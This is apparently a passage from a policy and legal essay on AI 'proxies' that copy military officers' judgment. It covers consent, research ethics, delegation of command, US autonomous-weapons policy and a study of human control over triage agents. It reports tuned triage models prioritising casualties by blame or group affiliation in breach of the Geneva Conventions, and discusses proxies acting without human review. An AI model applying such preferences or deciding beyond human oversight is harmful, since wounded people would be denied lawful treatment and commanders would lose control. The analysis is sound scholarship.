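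Bonagiri and colleagues call a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". Whether D6.1 was one depends on what Neal knew. The personas of enemy commanders that Eads suggests would be shadow twins by design, and nobody expects an army to ask the enemy's permission. Staffs have long tried to predict both opposing generals and their own colonels. D6.1 was new because the staff then worked under the prediction as if it were the colonel's guidance. Consent therefore seems to matter most when people use a copy in the officer's name.

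The copy can also outlast the arrangement that produced it. By the time his article appeared in September 2025, Eads had left the regiment for US Central Command. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes some civilian employers that already use AI copies of staff who have left. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) examines Chinese reactions to an AI persona of Zhang Xuefeng, a college-admissions adviser who had died. One person imagined an AI copy of a former colleague, built from messages and documents, that kept writing code, and asked who would be responsible for its mistakes. Another contrasted being buried with being kept at work for the living. Soldiers have more reason than most people to settle in advance whether their copies may be used after they leave or die.

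### Research rules and where they stop

An American officer's best protection comes from the rules on human-subjects research, but D6.1 probably fell outside them. Part 219 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the basic requirements, including informed consent, and DoD Instruction 3216.02 adds military ones. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints the instruction as amended in 2022. Change 2, a later amendment, took effect on 25 July 2025, according to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, so the reprint's exact wording needs checking against that version.

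Under the 2022 text, superiors may not influence their subordinates to take part in research, so a general may not pressure a colonel to become the subject of a modelling study. Superiors must also stay away from the sessions where researchers recruit their subordinates or obtain their consent. If a study carries more than minimal risk and recruits people in a group, an independent ombudsperson must be present. The consent form must mention any risk to the participant's security clearance or credentials.

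A separate statute, section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code, requires advance informed consent when Pentagon funds pay for research on a "human being as an experimental subject". The phrase covers an intervention or interaction whose main purpose is to obtain data about its own effect. Showing medics an AI's decisions to see whether they will delegate to it fits this definition. Measuring a colonel's priorities in order to copy them fits less well, because the researchers want to know about the colonel rather than the effect of their questions. Section 980 does not apply to studies exempt under Part 219, which can include simple surveys and interviews.

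All these protections depend on the work counting as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Eads, by contrast, wanted one regiment to plan faster. The instruction also excludes operational testing, evaluations meant only for the officials who run a programme, and "authorized operational activities". The Air Force reads that last exclusion narrowly, holding that a study designed to produce generalizable knowledge is never solely operational. But a proxy built purely for use is not research on any reading. Rather perversely, a colonel may get no ethics review when staff build a proxy for real casualties, yet would get one for answering probes in a laboratory study.

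Consent to research also does not cover operational use of the data. The instruction permits "broad consent", but under the federal rules this covers storing a person's information and reusing it in later research. It would not authorise a contractor to install the colonel's profile in a working hospital.

### Data protection and ownership

*Whose Knowledge Is It*, p4sc4l's newsletter article on copying workers' expertise, points out that consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) must be freely given, and that an employee's generally isn't. The gap in power is wider between a general and a colonel than between an employer and an employee. An army would more likely rely on its public duties as the legal basis, so it might not need the officer's consent.

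Defence exemptions weaken the officer's position further. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law, such as national security, though it is arguable how much of an army's ordinary staff work this covers. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the armed forces set aside many individual rights where defence requires it, but they still need a lawful basis for using the data. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a triage proxy exempt in a field hospital would come under the Act if it were moved to a civilian one.

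American officers have no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people access to records that federal agencies retrieve by name, but it lets an agency's staff use those records when their duties require it.

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that, even where data law applies in full, consent to data processing is not consent to being modelled. The right to correct errors is also hard to apply to an inference, because an officer can easily prove that a date of birth is wrong but would have trouble proving that 0.7 is the wrong score for risk.

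Copyright won't help the officer much either. US law gives no copyright in works that officers write as part of their duties, and in Britain the Crown generally owns such works. Neal could not have used copyright to keep his command philosophy out of D6.1. But an employer does not own an employee's general skill, and p4sc4l places the record of how an expert works somewhere between skill and property.

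Owning material about a person is easily mistaken for having that person's consent to use it. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, asked five AI systems whether a company could put a researcher's likeness in a skincare advertisement, under a rule that required the researcher's authorisation. With no licence on file, the systems never allowed it in 29 valid runs. When there was still no licence but a record of the image's origin named the company as the file's copyright holder, they allowed it in 8 of 30 runs, all involving an AI-generated picture of the researcher. When the file recorded an explicit refusal, they never allowed it, even with a record of the image's origin attached. This was a small test on one person's face, but it suggests that an officer who objects should get the objection in writing.

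### Whether an officer can be ordered to take part

No court is known to have decided whether a superior can order an officer to be modelled. According to Mondaq's *AI Digital Twins in the Workplace*, a civilian employee in Britain who refuses to be modelled is unlikely to be in fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires cooperation, and an employer who insists risks a claim for constructive dismissal. An officer, however, usually can't resign immediately, and disobeying a lawful order is an offence.

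The case for ordering an officer to let an AI system copy their judgment rests on duty and readiness. American military courts presume that an order is lawful if it relates to military duty. Armies already order officers to write down their guidance, explain their intent and undergo assessments, partly so that others can carry on without them. If a field hospital's only trauma surgeon could be killed tomorrow, the army has a good reason to record that surgeon's priorities.

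However, the US Manual for Courts-Martial does not allow an order to interfere with private rights or personal affairs unless the order has a valid military purpose. An officer who writes guidance chooses what to put in it, whereas a proxy keeps producing new statements that the officer hasn't seen. The probes used to build the proxy can also touch on matters of conscience, such as whether a blameless patient deserves treatment before a guilty one.

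Officers also have reason to worry about incriminating themselves. Article 31 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice forbids compelling anyone to answer questions that may incriminate them. It probably gives little protection for answers about a made-up triage scenario, since the officer confesses to nothing by answering. It matters more in an interview about real casualties, where an engineer calibrating a proxy and a criminal investigator could both ask "Why did you leave him until last?" and the honest answer would be the same. Even the made-up scenarios produce a record of what the officer was willing to do, which a prosecutor or promotion board might want to see.

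The most practical objection to copying an unwilling officer is that the copy would be bad. Caixin Global reports that when Chinese workers learned that employers were distilling their expertise into AI, a tool appeared that replaced the insights in their documents with "correct but useless nonsense". It drew more than four million views. A reluctant colonel could do the same without a tool by giving the textbook answer to every question, and the army would end up with a proxy that had the colonel's name but only repeated army doctrine.

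Refusing to answer probes may not prevent the copying, however. In *Training Your Replacement, One Keystroke at a Time*, the law professor Valerio De Stefano discusses Meta's reported plan to record US employees' clicks and keystrokes, so that they would train AI by doing their jobs. A system could learn from an officer's written orders in the same way, and the officer can't very well stop writing them.

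An order to record one's priorities for a successor is probably lawful, but pressure to join a research study is not. An order to let a machine keep deciding in the officer's name after the officer changes posts is the hardest to defend, because the officer no longer has any duty in that unit to justify it.

### Digital duplicates and patient predictors

Philosophers use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial recreation of a real person that can act with some independence. One proposed principle permits making and using a duplicate if the person gives informed and continuing consent, the duplicate does some good, the people dealing with it know what it is, someone takes reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the occasion doesn't call for the real person. Most of this carries over to officers. The officer should be able to try the duplicate before anyone else does, and to veto it. Some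 military occasions, such as relieving a captain of their post, do call for the real commander. The condition about harm is harder to meet, because files are easy to copy and a duplicate that gets out may be impossible to recall.

*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts and judging each use by its likely harm and whether that harm is proportionate. On that approach, permission to use a persona for planning does not extend to triage. *From Role to Person* (2026) is stricter and holds that a professional's AI twin should never impersonate the person or act on their behalf. That would allow a clearly labelled D6.1 to comment on drafts, but would rule out DARPA's autonomous surgeon even with the human surgeon's consent.

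Medicine offers a closer comparison. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes tuning a language model on a patient's own writings and records to estimate what treatment they would want if they could no longer say. Patients would decide in advance whether to have a predictor, what data it could use and how much weight it should get against relatives' views. A patient might allow medical records but not social media posts, just as an officer might allow written orders but not a subordinate's impressions. If the patient never consented, the options range from seeking a relative's consent to going without a predictor, and the paper doesn't recommend one.

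Critics doubt that such a system could be accurate enough or could understand a patient's reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that the alternative is a distressed relative who often guesses wrong. They cite an early prototype that was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which at least matches typical estimates for human surrogates.

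This defence is much weaker for an officer proxy. An unconscious patient can't answer, but someone can often wake the colonel, and if not, a deputy has the authority to decide and can see the casualty. The patient's predictor also guides treatment of the patient who agreed to it, whereas the colonel's proxy decides what happens to other people's bodies. Even careful consent from the colonel doesn't include consent from the people with the most to lose.

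### Whether consent makes the officer answerable

Suppose a colonel signs a consent form, and a year later the proxy leaves a treatable casualty to die. The proxy required the colonel's signature, but it also required the engineers' work and the hospital's decision to install it. The colonel's responsibility depends more on what the colonel vouched for and could control. An officer who only agreed to be measured is responsible for having answered honestly. If the officer also tried the finished proxy and certified it as a fair copy, an inquiry can reasonably ask what that certificate was based on. The deploying commander is responsible for switching the proxy on, regardless of whose judgment it copies. Criminal liability as a commander depends on control over the forces involved, which a consent form doesn't create.

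Courts don't ordinarily punish people for something they would have done but didn't do. People will still be tempted to hold the colonel responsible because the proxy did what the colonel would have done. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer, Maya, whose colleagues blame her because her twin acted "as her", while the company that sold the twin points out that it learned from her data. If the proxy chose exactly as the colonel would have, that is a reason to question the colonel's priorities and perhaps to retrain the colonel.

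Consent should still carry some responsibility, because otherwise officers would sign without checking what they were agreeing to. Medics may also follow the proxy because it has the colonel's name on it, so it is fair to expect a colonel who has lent that name to speak up on learning that the copy is wrong.

Refusing to be copied gives only limited protection to an officer who remains in command. If Neal had refused and his staff had used D6.1 anyway, he would still have commanded the regiment and could have told them to stop. An officer who has left the unit has much better protection, particularly with a written refusal as evidence that others used the copy without permission. Refusing also shouldn't count against an officer if someone later argues that a proxy would have saved a life, since nobody has a general duty to be copied.

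### The people who never agreed

A captain who drops an idea because D6.1 responded unfavourably has acted on a judgment that the colonel never made, and may not know where it came from. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish between a message from Maya herself, one labelled as her twin's, and one that the twin drafted and she approved, because each gives the recipient different grounds for relying on it. Labels would help the captain, and so would a right to take the matter to the colonel. The British trial concealed the AI, which is defensible in an experiment but would not be in a working headquarters.

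Casualties have even less say, because they rarely choose their medic and nobody can stop to ask them in a mass-casualty event. Requiring their consent to every use of a proxy would therefore be unrealistic. Their protection has to come from limits on what the proxy may decide and from a human who can overrule it.

If the army studies the proxy's performance on casualties while treating them, the casualties may be research subjects too. If section 980 applies, an unconscious soldier's legal representative can consent only if the investigator intends the research to benefit that soldier. The Pentagon can waive advance consent only for research on a medical product that the department needs and that may directly benefit the person. The Air Force's text also prohibits research on prisoners of war and detainees, except for investigational drugs and devices used to diagnose or treat them with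 their consent. A hospital that sends every casualty's data to a proxy study, including data from wounded prisoners, could easily break this rule by accident.

### What a usable consent would contain

For the surgeon in DARPA's example, the scope should specify the hospital, the task and the level of use. It might allow the proxy to recommend an order of treatment to that hospital's staff, but not to make the decision itself, appraise subordinates or plan operations. Ren proposes testing the scope by sending the system a request outside it and seeing whether the system blocks the request. The form should also specify whether investigators or promotion boards may see the surgeon's answers, though a promise from the hospital won't necessarily bind a prosecutor.

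Permission should expire when the surgeon hands over the post, or after a fixed period such as six months if that comes sooner. It should end at death unless the surgeon has chosen otherwise in writing. A successor who wants to keep the proxy would have to ask again.

Before anyone else uses the proxy, the surgeon should be able to inspect the source material, the resulting profile and a sample of decisions, including some the proxy is likely to get wrong. In Neal's case, that would have meant reading what Eads told ChatGPT about him. The surgeon should also have access to the decision logs afterwards, in order to find the errors a surgeon has a duty to report.

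A surgeon may withdraw consent while the hospital is relying on the proxy. The hospital could then remove the surgeon's name and profile at once and switch the system to priorities it has approved as its own. Removing the profile is easy if it is a short list of numbers kept outside the language model, and much harder if engineers have trained the surgeon's answers into the model. The hospital should still keep a sealed copy of the profile with the logs, so that an inquiry into an earlier death can examine it.

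The surgeon should also hear about changes before they take effect. Moving the proxy to another hospital or letting it decide without review requires a new agreement. Replacing the underlying language model does too, because the same profile can produce different decisions in a new model, and the surgeon has inspected only the old one.

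## Which decisions may be delegated to the proxy

In an armed force, authority comes with a post, and whoever holds the post can delegate only as much of it as the regulations allow. A surgeon who agrees to be copied therefore does not give the copy any authority by agreeing.

### What a commander passes on and what stays

Under the 2020 edition of Army Regulation 600-20, the US Army's main regulation on command, commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They may assign parts of their authority to subordinate commanders and staff and hold them responsible for how they use it, but they keep overall responsibility. Article 0802 of US Navy Regulations makes a commanding officer's responsibility "absolute", subject to narrow exceptions, and delegating authority to subordinates does not relieve the officer of any of it. The British Army's 2010 doctrine publication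 *Operations*, since replaced, took the same position.

Under the Army's rule, a colonel who delegates to a major answers for choosing, instructing and supervising the major, and the major answers for what he or she then does. If the colonel delegates to a proxy instead, the colonel's responsibility is the same, but nobody answers for the proxy's actions in the way a major would.

Under American policy, a machine cannot be a link in the chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI in national security, defines that chain as a "succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control run. States that met at the United Nations in 2019 to discuss autonomous weapons agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The law professor Chris Jenks, who quotes this statement in the Lieber Institute's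 *Responsible AI Symposium*, considers the point beyond reasonable debate because machines cannot assume legal obligations.

Jenks cautions that people often accept that nobody may be to blame when a crewed aircraft mistakes a school for a command post, yet expect to find someone to blame when an AI-enabled aircraft makes the same mistake on an identical mission under the same commander. The rule that responsibility stays with the commander identifies who has to answer questions afterwards, but it does not make that person guilty.

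### How officers already act through other people

A chief of staff routinely issues orders in the commander's name. In US Army correspondence, the words "FOR THE COMMANDER" appear above the signature, so the reader can see whose authority is being used and who is using it. The chief of staff is accountable because they are an officer under orders whom the commander can correct, dismiss or send for trial. They can also tell when a matter is unusual enough to refer to the commander. Engineers could give a proxy a rule for referring unusual cases upwards, but they could not make it accountable in the same way, because it has no career to lose.

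The US Navy lets a commanding officer authorise subordinates in writing to sign letters "by direction". Under its correspondence manual, the commanding officer must personally sign some documents, including those that set policy and some that concern military justice. The manual also covers rubber stamps of an officer's signature, which are a primitive sort of proxy. Anyone authorised to use the stamp must write their own initials next to each impression. A duty officer could initial an AI proxy's outputs in the same way, provided the officer had read them.

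A deputy is a different case, because a deputy who takes over becomes the commander rather than acting for one. If an American commander dies, is disabled or is absent, command normally passes to the next senior eligible soldier who is assigned to the unit and present for duty. That soldier then decides as they see fit and isn't expected to imitate the predecessor. The predecessor's proxy has neither the rank nor the eligibility to take command, so the deputy could at most consult it about what the predecessor would probably have wanted.

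Britain's Carltona principle comes closest to what the builders of an officer proxy might want, because the delegate's decision counts in law as the principal's own. During the Second World War, an official signed a notice requisitioning Carltona Ltd's factory. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In 1943 the Court of Appeal held that the minister did not have to, because ministers have too many functions to perform each in person. Their officials act as the minister, and the minister answers to Parliament, including for giving the work to someone too junior to do it competently.

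The principle applies to government departments rather than military units, and it does not cover every decision. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the Northern Ireland Secretary should have personally considered whether to detain Gerry Adams without trial, though Parliament later legislated to validate such orders. The principle also presupposes a human official who works under the minister's control and can be asked for reasons.

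Parliament has allowed delegation to machines in at least one field. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. An army that wanted a proxy's decisions to count as the colonel's would probably need a similar provision that made a named person responsible for the proxy. The existing rules on delegation were written for people and would be hard to interpret as covering a proxy.

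### Reserved decisions, delegable decisions and staff work

Under American military law, a proxy cannot convene a court-martial or punish minor offences without trial. A commander cannot delegate the first power at all. A general or admiral in command may delegate the second, but only to a principal assistant, and only where service regulations permit it.

Even asking the proxy for a prediction is risky in disciplinary matters. Suppose a captain who is considering a soldier's punishment asks the proxy what the colonel would like to see. Military law protects the captain's independent discretion, and the soldier's lawyer could argue that the colonel's supposed wishes had improperly influenced the outcome. That argument would be hard to answer, since the colonel may never have expressed a wish. A sensible commander deploying the proxy would block all disciplinary questions.

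Authority to approve a strike can usually be delegated, but rules of engagement often reserve certain strikes, such as those likely to kill many civilians, for a particular rank or post. Whoever holds that position can delegate the authority only as far as the rules permit. The legal duties that go with an attack also fall on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise treats the rules on attacks as obligations of persons, not of weapons.

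Triage is one of many decisions that one trained person can hand to another. Military hospitals normally give it to an experienced clinician, who need not be the commander. Staff work such as drafting, calculating and comparing plans is a level below these decisions and is not binding until someone with authority approves it.

| Decision | Who may make it now | What a proxy could do |
|---|---|---|
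| Convening a court-martial | The commander in person | Clerical work at most |
| Approving a strike | Whoever holds the authority under the rules of engagement | Recommend; if it engages targets itself, weapons policy applies |
| Order of treatment | The clinician in charge, or another trained person | Recommend; deciding alone is legally untested |
| Comparing draft plans | Any competent staff officer | Draft and compare, with a staff officer checking |

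A proxy therefore sits most securely where it only recommends. It may also be lawful for a commander to adopt a rule in advance and have the proxy apply it, within limits and under a named person's supervision. In that case the commander has used a tool rather than appointed a delegate. The legal weight then falls on the moment when the commander adopted the rule, and on how much the commander knew about what the proxy would do with it. (Whether the rule contains preferences that the law forbids is a further check.)

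The Pentagon's advisers set a fairly high standard for a commander's decision to use an AI system. According to Jenks, the document supporting the Pentagon's AI principles described that decision as voluntary, intentional and informed. Jenks doubts that commanders can always be informed, partly because designers fix a system's tolerance for risk before commanders receive it. A proxy of the deploying commander might reduce this problem, since it is meant to have the commander's own tolerance for risk. If a successor uses the proxy, the problem remains and may be worse, because the tolerance belongs to a predecessor whom the successor may never have met.

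### Whether an output is an order

Suppose a medic receives a message in the colonel's name: "Send casualty 14 to surgery next." Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, the form of an order and the means of sending it do not matter as long as it is understandable, so a colonel can give an order through software as well as by radio. But the order must come from someone with authority to give it, and the offence of failing to obey covers orders issued by "a member of the armed forces", which a proxy is not.

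No court appears to have decided whether a proxy's output can be an order, but the Australian tax case *Pintarich* is a useful comparison. An official entered details into a template system, which generated a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. The letter appeared to let the taxpayer settle a debt, including the interest, for a lump sum. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that nobody had decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation and that an authority should not be free to disown what it had sent.

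The majority's reasoning implies that the planning guidance from D6.1, the chatbot persona of Colonel Neal, was not Neal's guidance until Neal adopted it. Kerr's reasoning would give a staff that received it through official channels a fair claim to rely on it. The majority's view fits military law better, because a soldier can go to prison for disobeying an order and ought to know that a person with authority wanted it carried out.

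The colonel could solve the problem in advance with a written order telling staff to follow the sequence on the screen unless the clinician on duty overrides it. A medic who follows the screen is then obeying the colonel rather than the system. The order cannot authorise anything that the colonel could not lawfully order directly. It may also remain in force after the colonel leaves, so a successor should cancel it or reissue it under their own name.

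Without such an order, a medic who doubts that the message reflects the colonel's will should ask the colonel, or whoever is in command at the time, whether the colonel gave or adopted the instruction. That question is easier to answer than whether the message sounds like the colonel, which will always be true of a good proxy's messages.

When there is no time to ask, the medic should fall back on clinical judgment and the last guidance a human gave, and write down what the message said and why they departed from it. With weapons, the safer course is usually to hold fire until a human confirms, except in self-defence. If the act would be plainly unlawful, the subordinate must refuse, no matter who sent the message.

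Subordinates also have a selfish reason to check. American military law gives a defence to someone who obeyed an order without knowing it was unlawful, unless a person of ordinary sense would have known. If the output was never an order, that defence may not be available, and the medic would have to argue that they honestly mistook it for one. A label on every message, such as "prediction, not seen by Col. Neal" or "adopted by Col. Neal, 03:40", would prevent much of this confusion.

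### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific about weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

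The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or systems that are not weapon systems, so it excludes D6.1 and a triage proxy even when lives depend on them. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply to both because the department adopted them for non-combat uses too, but the principle of responsibility requires only in general terms that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they use.

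Suppose engineers connect a proxy of an air-defence officer to a missile battery. If the proxy only suggests targets and a human operator selects them, the battery is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval from senior Pentagon officials. If the proxy selects and engages targets itself, three senior officials generally have to approve the system before formal development and three before fielding. The directive exempts systems that defend a base or a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack, provided an operator supervises them and they engage objects rather than people. Air defence is therefore where a proxy could be given authority over weapons with the least scrutiny.

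Retuning such a proxy to a new officer might require a new legal review. An approved weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that they fall outside what the reviewers considered. It is unclear whether a different officer's appetite for risk would be a big enough change, but reviewers could settle this by approving a range of profiles at the outset.

The weapon must also complete engagements in a way that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask for more input. A proxy doesn't meet this requirement merely because it is made of a commander's preferences, though a contractor might argue that it does. An intention concerns a particular engagement at a particular place and time, so a profile that engineers measured months earlier on made-up scenarios can't contain it.

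Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* traces the vagueness to a deliberate American position, explained at the United Nations in 2016, that the right level depends on the circumstances. The article gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them individually. If the swarm carried a proxy, someone would be tempted to let it decide as the brigade commander would have. The proxy's judgment would be plausible, but the human judgment would still have covered only the original formation.

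Just Security points out that it is also unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that plan and carry out several steps alongside a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. By that definition, a proxy that selected targets could be subject to weapons policy even if the missiles belonged to someone else.

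The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The 2025 changes came from Congress. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying waivers under the directive and on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit them if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no replacement appears to be public. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest available, but anyone relying on it should check for a successor first.

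The Pentagon has described the directive as stricter than its text. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told reporters that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive. The 2023 text does not require this, and its approval process exists for weapons that can engage targets without a human operator. The same official said responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", which is consistent with the rules on delegation.

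Congress may write more of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence act that a Senate committee finished in June. The draft would require systems to let humans supervise, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association thought the Senate's rules might not become law. For a proxy, the record-keeping clause could matter most, since it would require the military to record which officer's profile was running and how it affected the choice.

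### What other governments say about human command

Allied governments use similar terms for human control, but some are stronger than others. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". It also reports that 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in September 2025. None of these phrases settles whether a person who switches on a proxy has exercised enough control over what it does hours later.

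China's military press is the most emphatic that the last word belongs to a human commander rather than a machine. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the army's official newspaper and found that 45 said this outright in 2018 and 153 did in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the increase partly reflects greater coverage of the subject. Still, the newspaper has kept its position through years of growing enthusiasm for AI. It argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war, and the American rule bars a proxy from replacing the major for a similar reason.

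Lim cautions that the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, so its articles show what the institution is willing to print rather than what officers think or what the army will do. But purges had reduced the commission from seven members to two by 2026, and neither was an experienced field commander. This gives the army an unusually strong motive to replace the commanders it has lost with software.

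### How much control people keep in practice

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to find a way to measure "meaningful human control". They had 21 people without medical training play a physician during a pandemic. Each round involved assigning 16 fictitious patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home. After a round alone, each participant worked with a software agent in three ways, in random order. In one round, the agent gave information and advice, and the human decided. In another, the human chose which patients to hand to the agent. In the third, the agent assigned all the patients, following instructions fixed beforehand.

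Before the rounds in which the agent made decisions, participants answered questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. In those rounds, the agent had a profile of the participant's values, which made it a crude proxy for that person.

A medical expert had judged which choices complied with the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants split the patients with the agent, and next highest when the agent only advised them. When the agent decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when participants worked alone. More simulated patients also survived when the agent advised or took a share of the patients than when it decided everything, though the health model behind those figures was not claimed to be medically valid.

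The paper's abstract reports that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised or took only some patients, but their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Participants did report a lighter moral burden when the agent decided everything. If these results hold for real clinicians, a surgeon could hand over every decision, feel relieved, and barely sense the loss of control.

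Giving the system a participant's personal profile seems to have done almost nothing to make its decisions reflect that person's values. Van den Bosch and colleagues scored each choice +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated. The average was close to zero in every arrangement, and slightly negative, at −0.14, when an agent given those values made all the choices. They suspect that their short questionnaire was a poor way to elicit values. The scoring may also be at fault, since it could count sending a favoured patient home as going against the participant's values even if the patient was barely ill.

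Many participants also realized that following the guidelines for each patient in turn would fill the intensive-care beds too early, so they sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep a bed free for someone worse. The agents could not adjust to this change of plan. A colonel's proxy that applied last month's priorities one casualty at a time could also fill the beds too early. Letting the surgeon on duty choose which casualties to hand over to the proxy, as participants did in the most compliant arrangement, would at least leave someone free to plan for the casualties on the next helicopter.

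## Which of the officer's preferences the law forbids copying

A commander may use a proxy to apply a rule only if the rule is lawful, but researchers have measured some preferences that no medic may lawfully act on. Copying such a preference more accurately makes the proxy break the law more reliably. Two of the four attributes in the British trial, merit and affiliation, are unlawful grounds for deciding who gets treated first. Quality of life is partly unlawful as a ground, while medics may legitimately differ about how much weight to give the number of lives saved. Researchers can lawfully measure all four because made-up scenarios harm nobody, and a legal problem arises only when a hospital uses a proxy based on the results.

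### Blame and comradeship

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one before another. The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Article 10 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* protects wounded civilians too, and allows no distinction among the wounded on "any grounds other than medical ones". Article 12 binds every state, but the Protocol does not bind the United States. The ethical principles that the World Medical Association and other bodies adopted in 2015 similarly allow distinctions only for clinical need and available resources.

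Blame for the violence is not a medical ground. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, give an example in which a bomber has massive bleeding from an abdominal wound and a victim has moderate bleeding from the arm. An untuned model treats the bomber first. A system tuned to give moral judgement a high priority treats the victim first, because the bomber intentionally harmed others. By the engineers' measure this is a success, since the system matched its target, but a medic who did it for that reason would breach Article 12. (A bomber who is still reaching for a detonator is a different matter, because the law protects the wounded only while they refrain from hostile acts.)

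In the British trial, Dstl wanted to know whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when all the injuries were comparable. This is the most difficult test of affiliation, because medical reasons can't decide between two equally urgent casualties and the medic has to use something else. Treating the nearer casualty first, or the one who arrived first, is harmless. Treating a comrade before an enemy prisoner is a distinction by nationality, and the prisoner may die waiting. Choosing between two soldiers of the same army by regiment is further from the grounds Article 12 lists, but it still isn't a medical reason.

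*Caring for Compatriots* argues that it may sometimes be permissible to treat soldiers according to their identity, because military necessity puts a people's collective interests above those of individuals. But it presents this as a case for sometimes violating international law or medical ethics, so it doesn't help a hospital whose proxy must be lawful.

The same choice can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. In another example from Adams and colleagues, a soldier from the medic's unit has substantial internal injuries and an enemy fighter has a severe puncture wound to the thigh. A system tuned to strong in-group bias treats the soldier first, citing closer group affiliation. A medic who acted for that reason would be acting unlawfully, but a surgeon might lawfully make the same choice because internal bleeding can kill quickly and a tourniquet won't stop it.

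Setting the officer's in-group bias to zero doesn't make the proxy neutral. In the example, the software scores treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, so the option nearest to a target of 0 is to treat the enemy first, even if the soldier is bleeding to death. To make the proxy neutral, engineers have to remove the attribute from the calculation.

For some attributes, only one end of the scale is unlawful. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which also tests tuned systems on military triage, describes high fairness as treating people solely by medical need and urgency, regardless of group membership, past actions or social status. This description almost paraphrases Article 12, so an officer who scores low on fairness needs retraining, and a proxy should not copy that preference.

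### Quality of life and number of lives

Predictions about recovery are partly medical. The Simons Center (2026), in a collection on military ethics, describes the US Army's "immediate" triage category as covering patients who need care at once to save life, limb or eyesight. A surgeon can therefore put someone first because they would lose a leg if treatment were delayed. But a surgeon who puts someone last because they already lack a leg, when that doesn't affect their chances, is judging what their life is worth. A document in MEDBOX, an online library for humanitarian health workers, notes that the "similar criteria" in the law can include disability, and refers readers to the Red Cross commentary on the First Convention.

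Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify this bias against severely disabled patients. They add that results may depart from medical standards if a system leans towards the reasoning of one person or a few. A surgeon's colleagues may notice and object when the surgeon undervalues disabled patients, but they may defer to a proxy that carries the surgeon's authority.

Comparative regression makes this worse because it weakens the language model's own tendency to give caring and fair answers. Adams and colleagues found that, on moral questions, the method matched a target of zero on every attribute, including care and fairness, about as accurately as a target of one.

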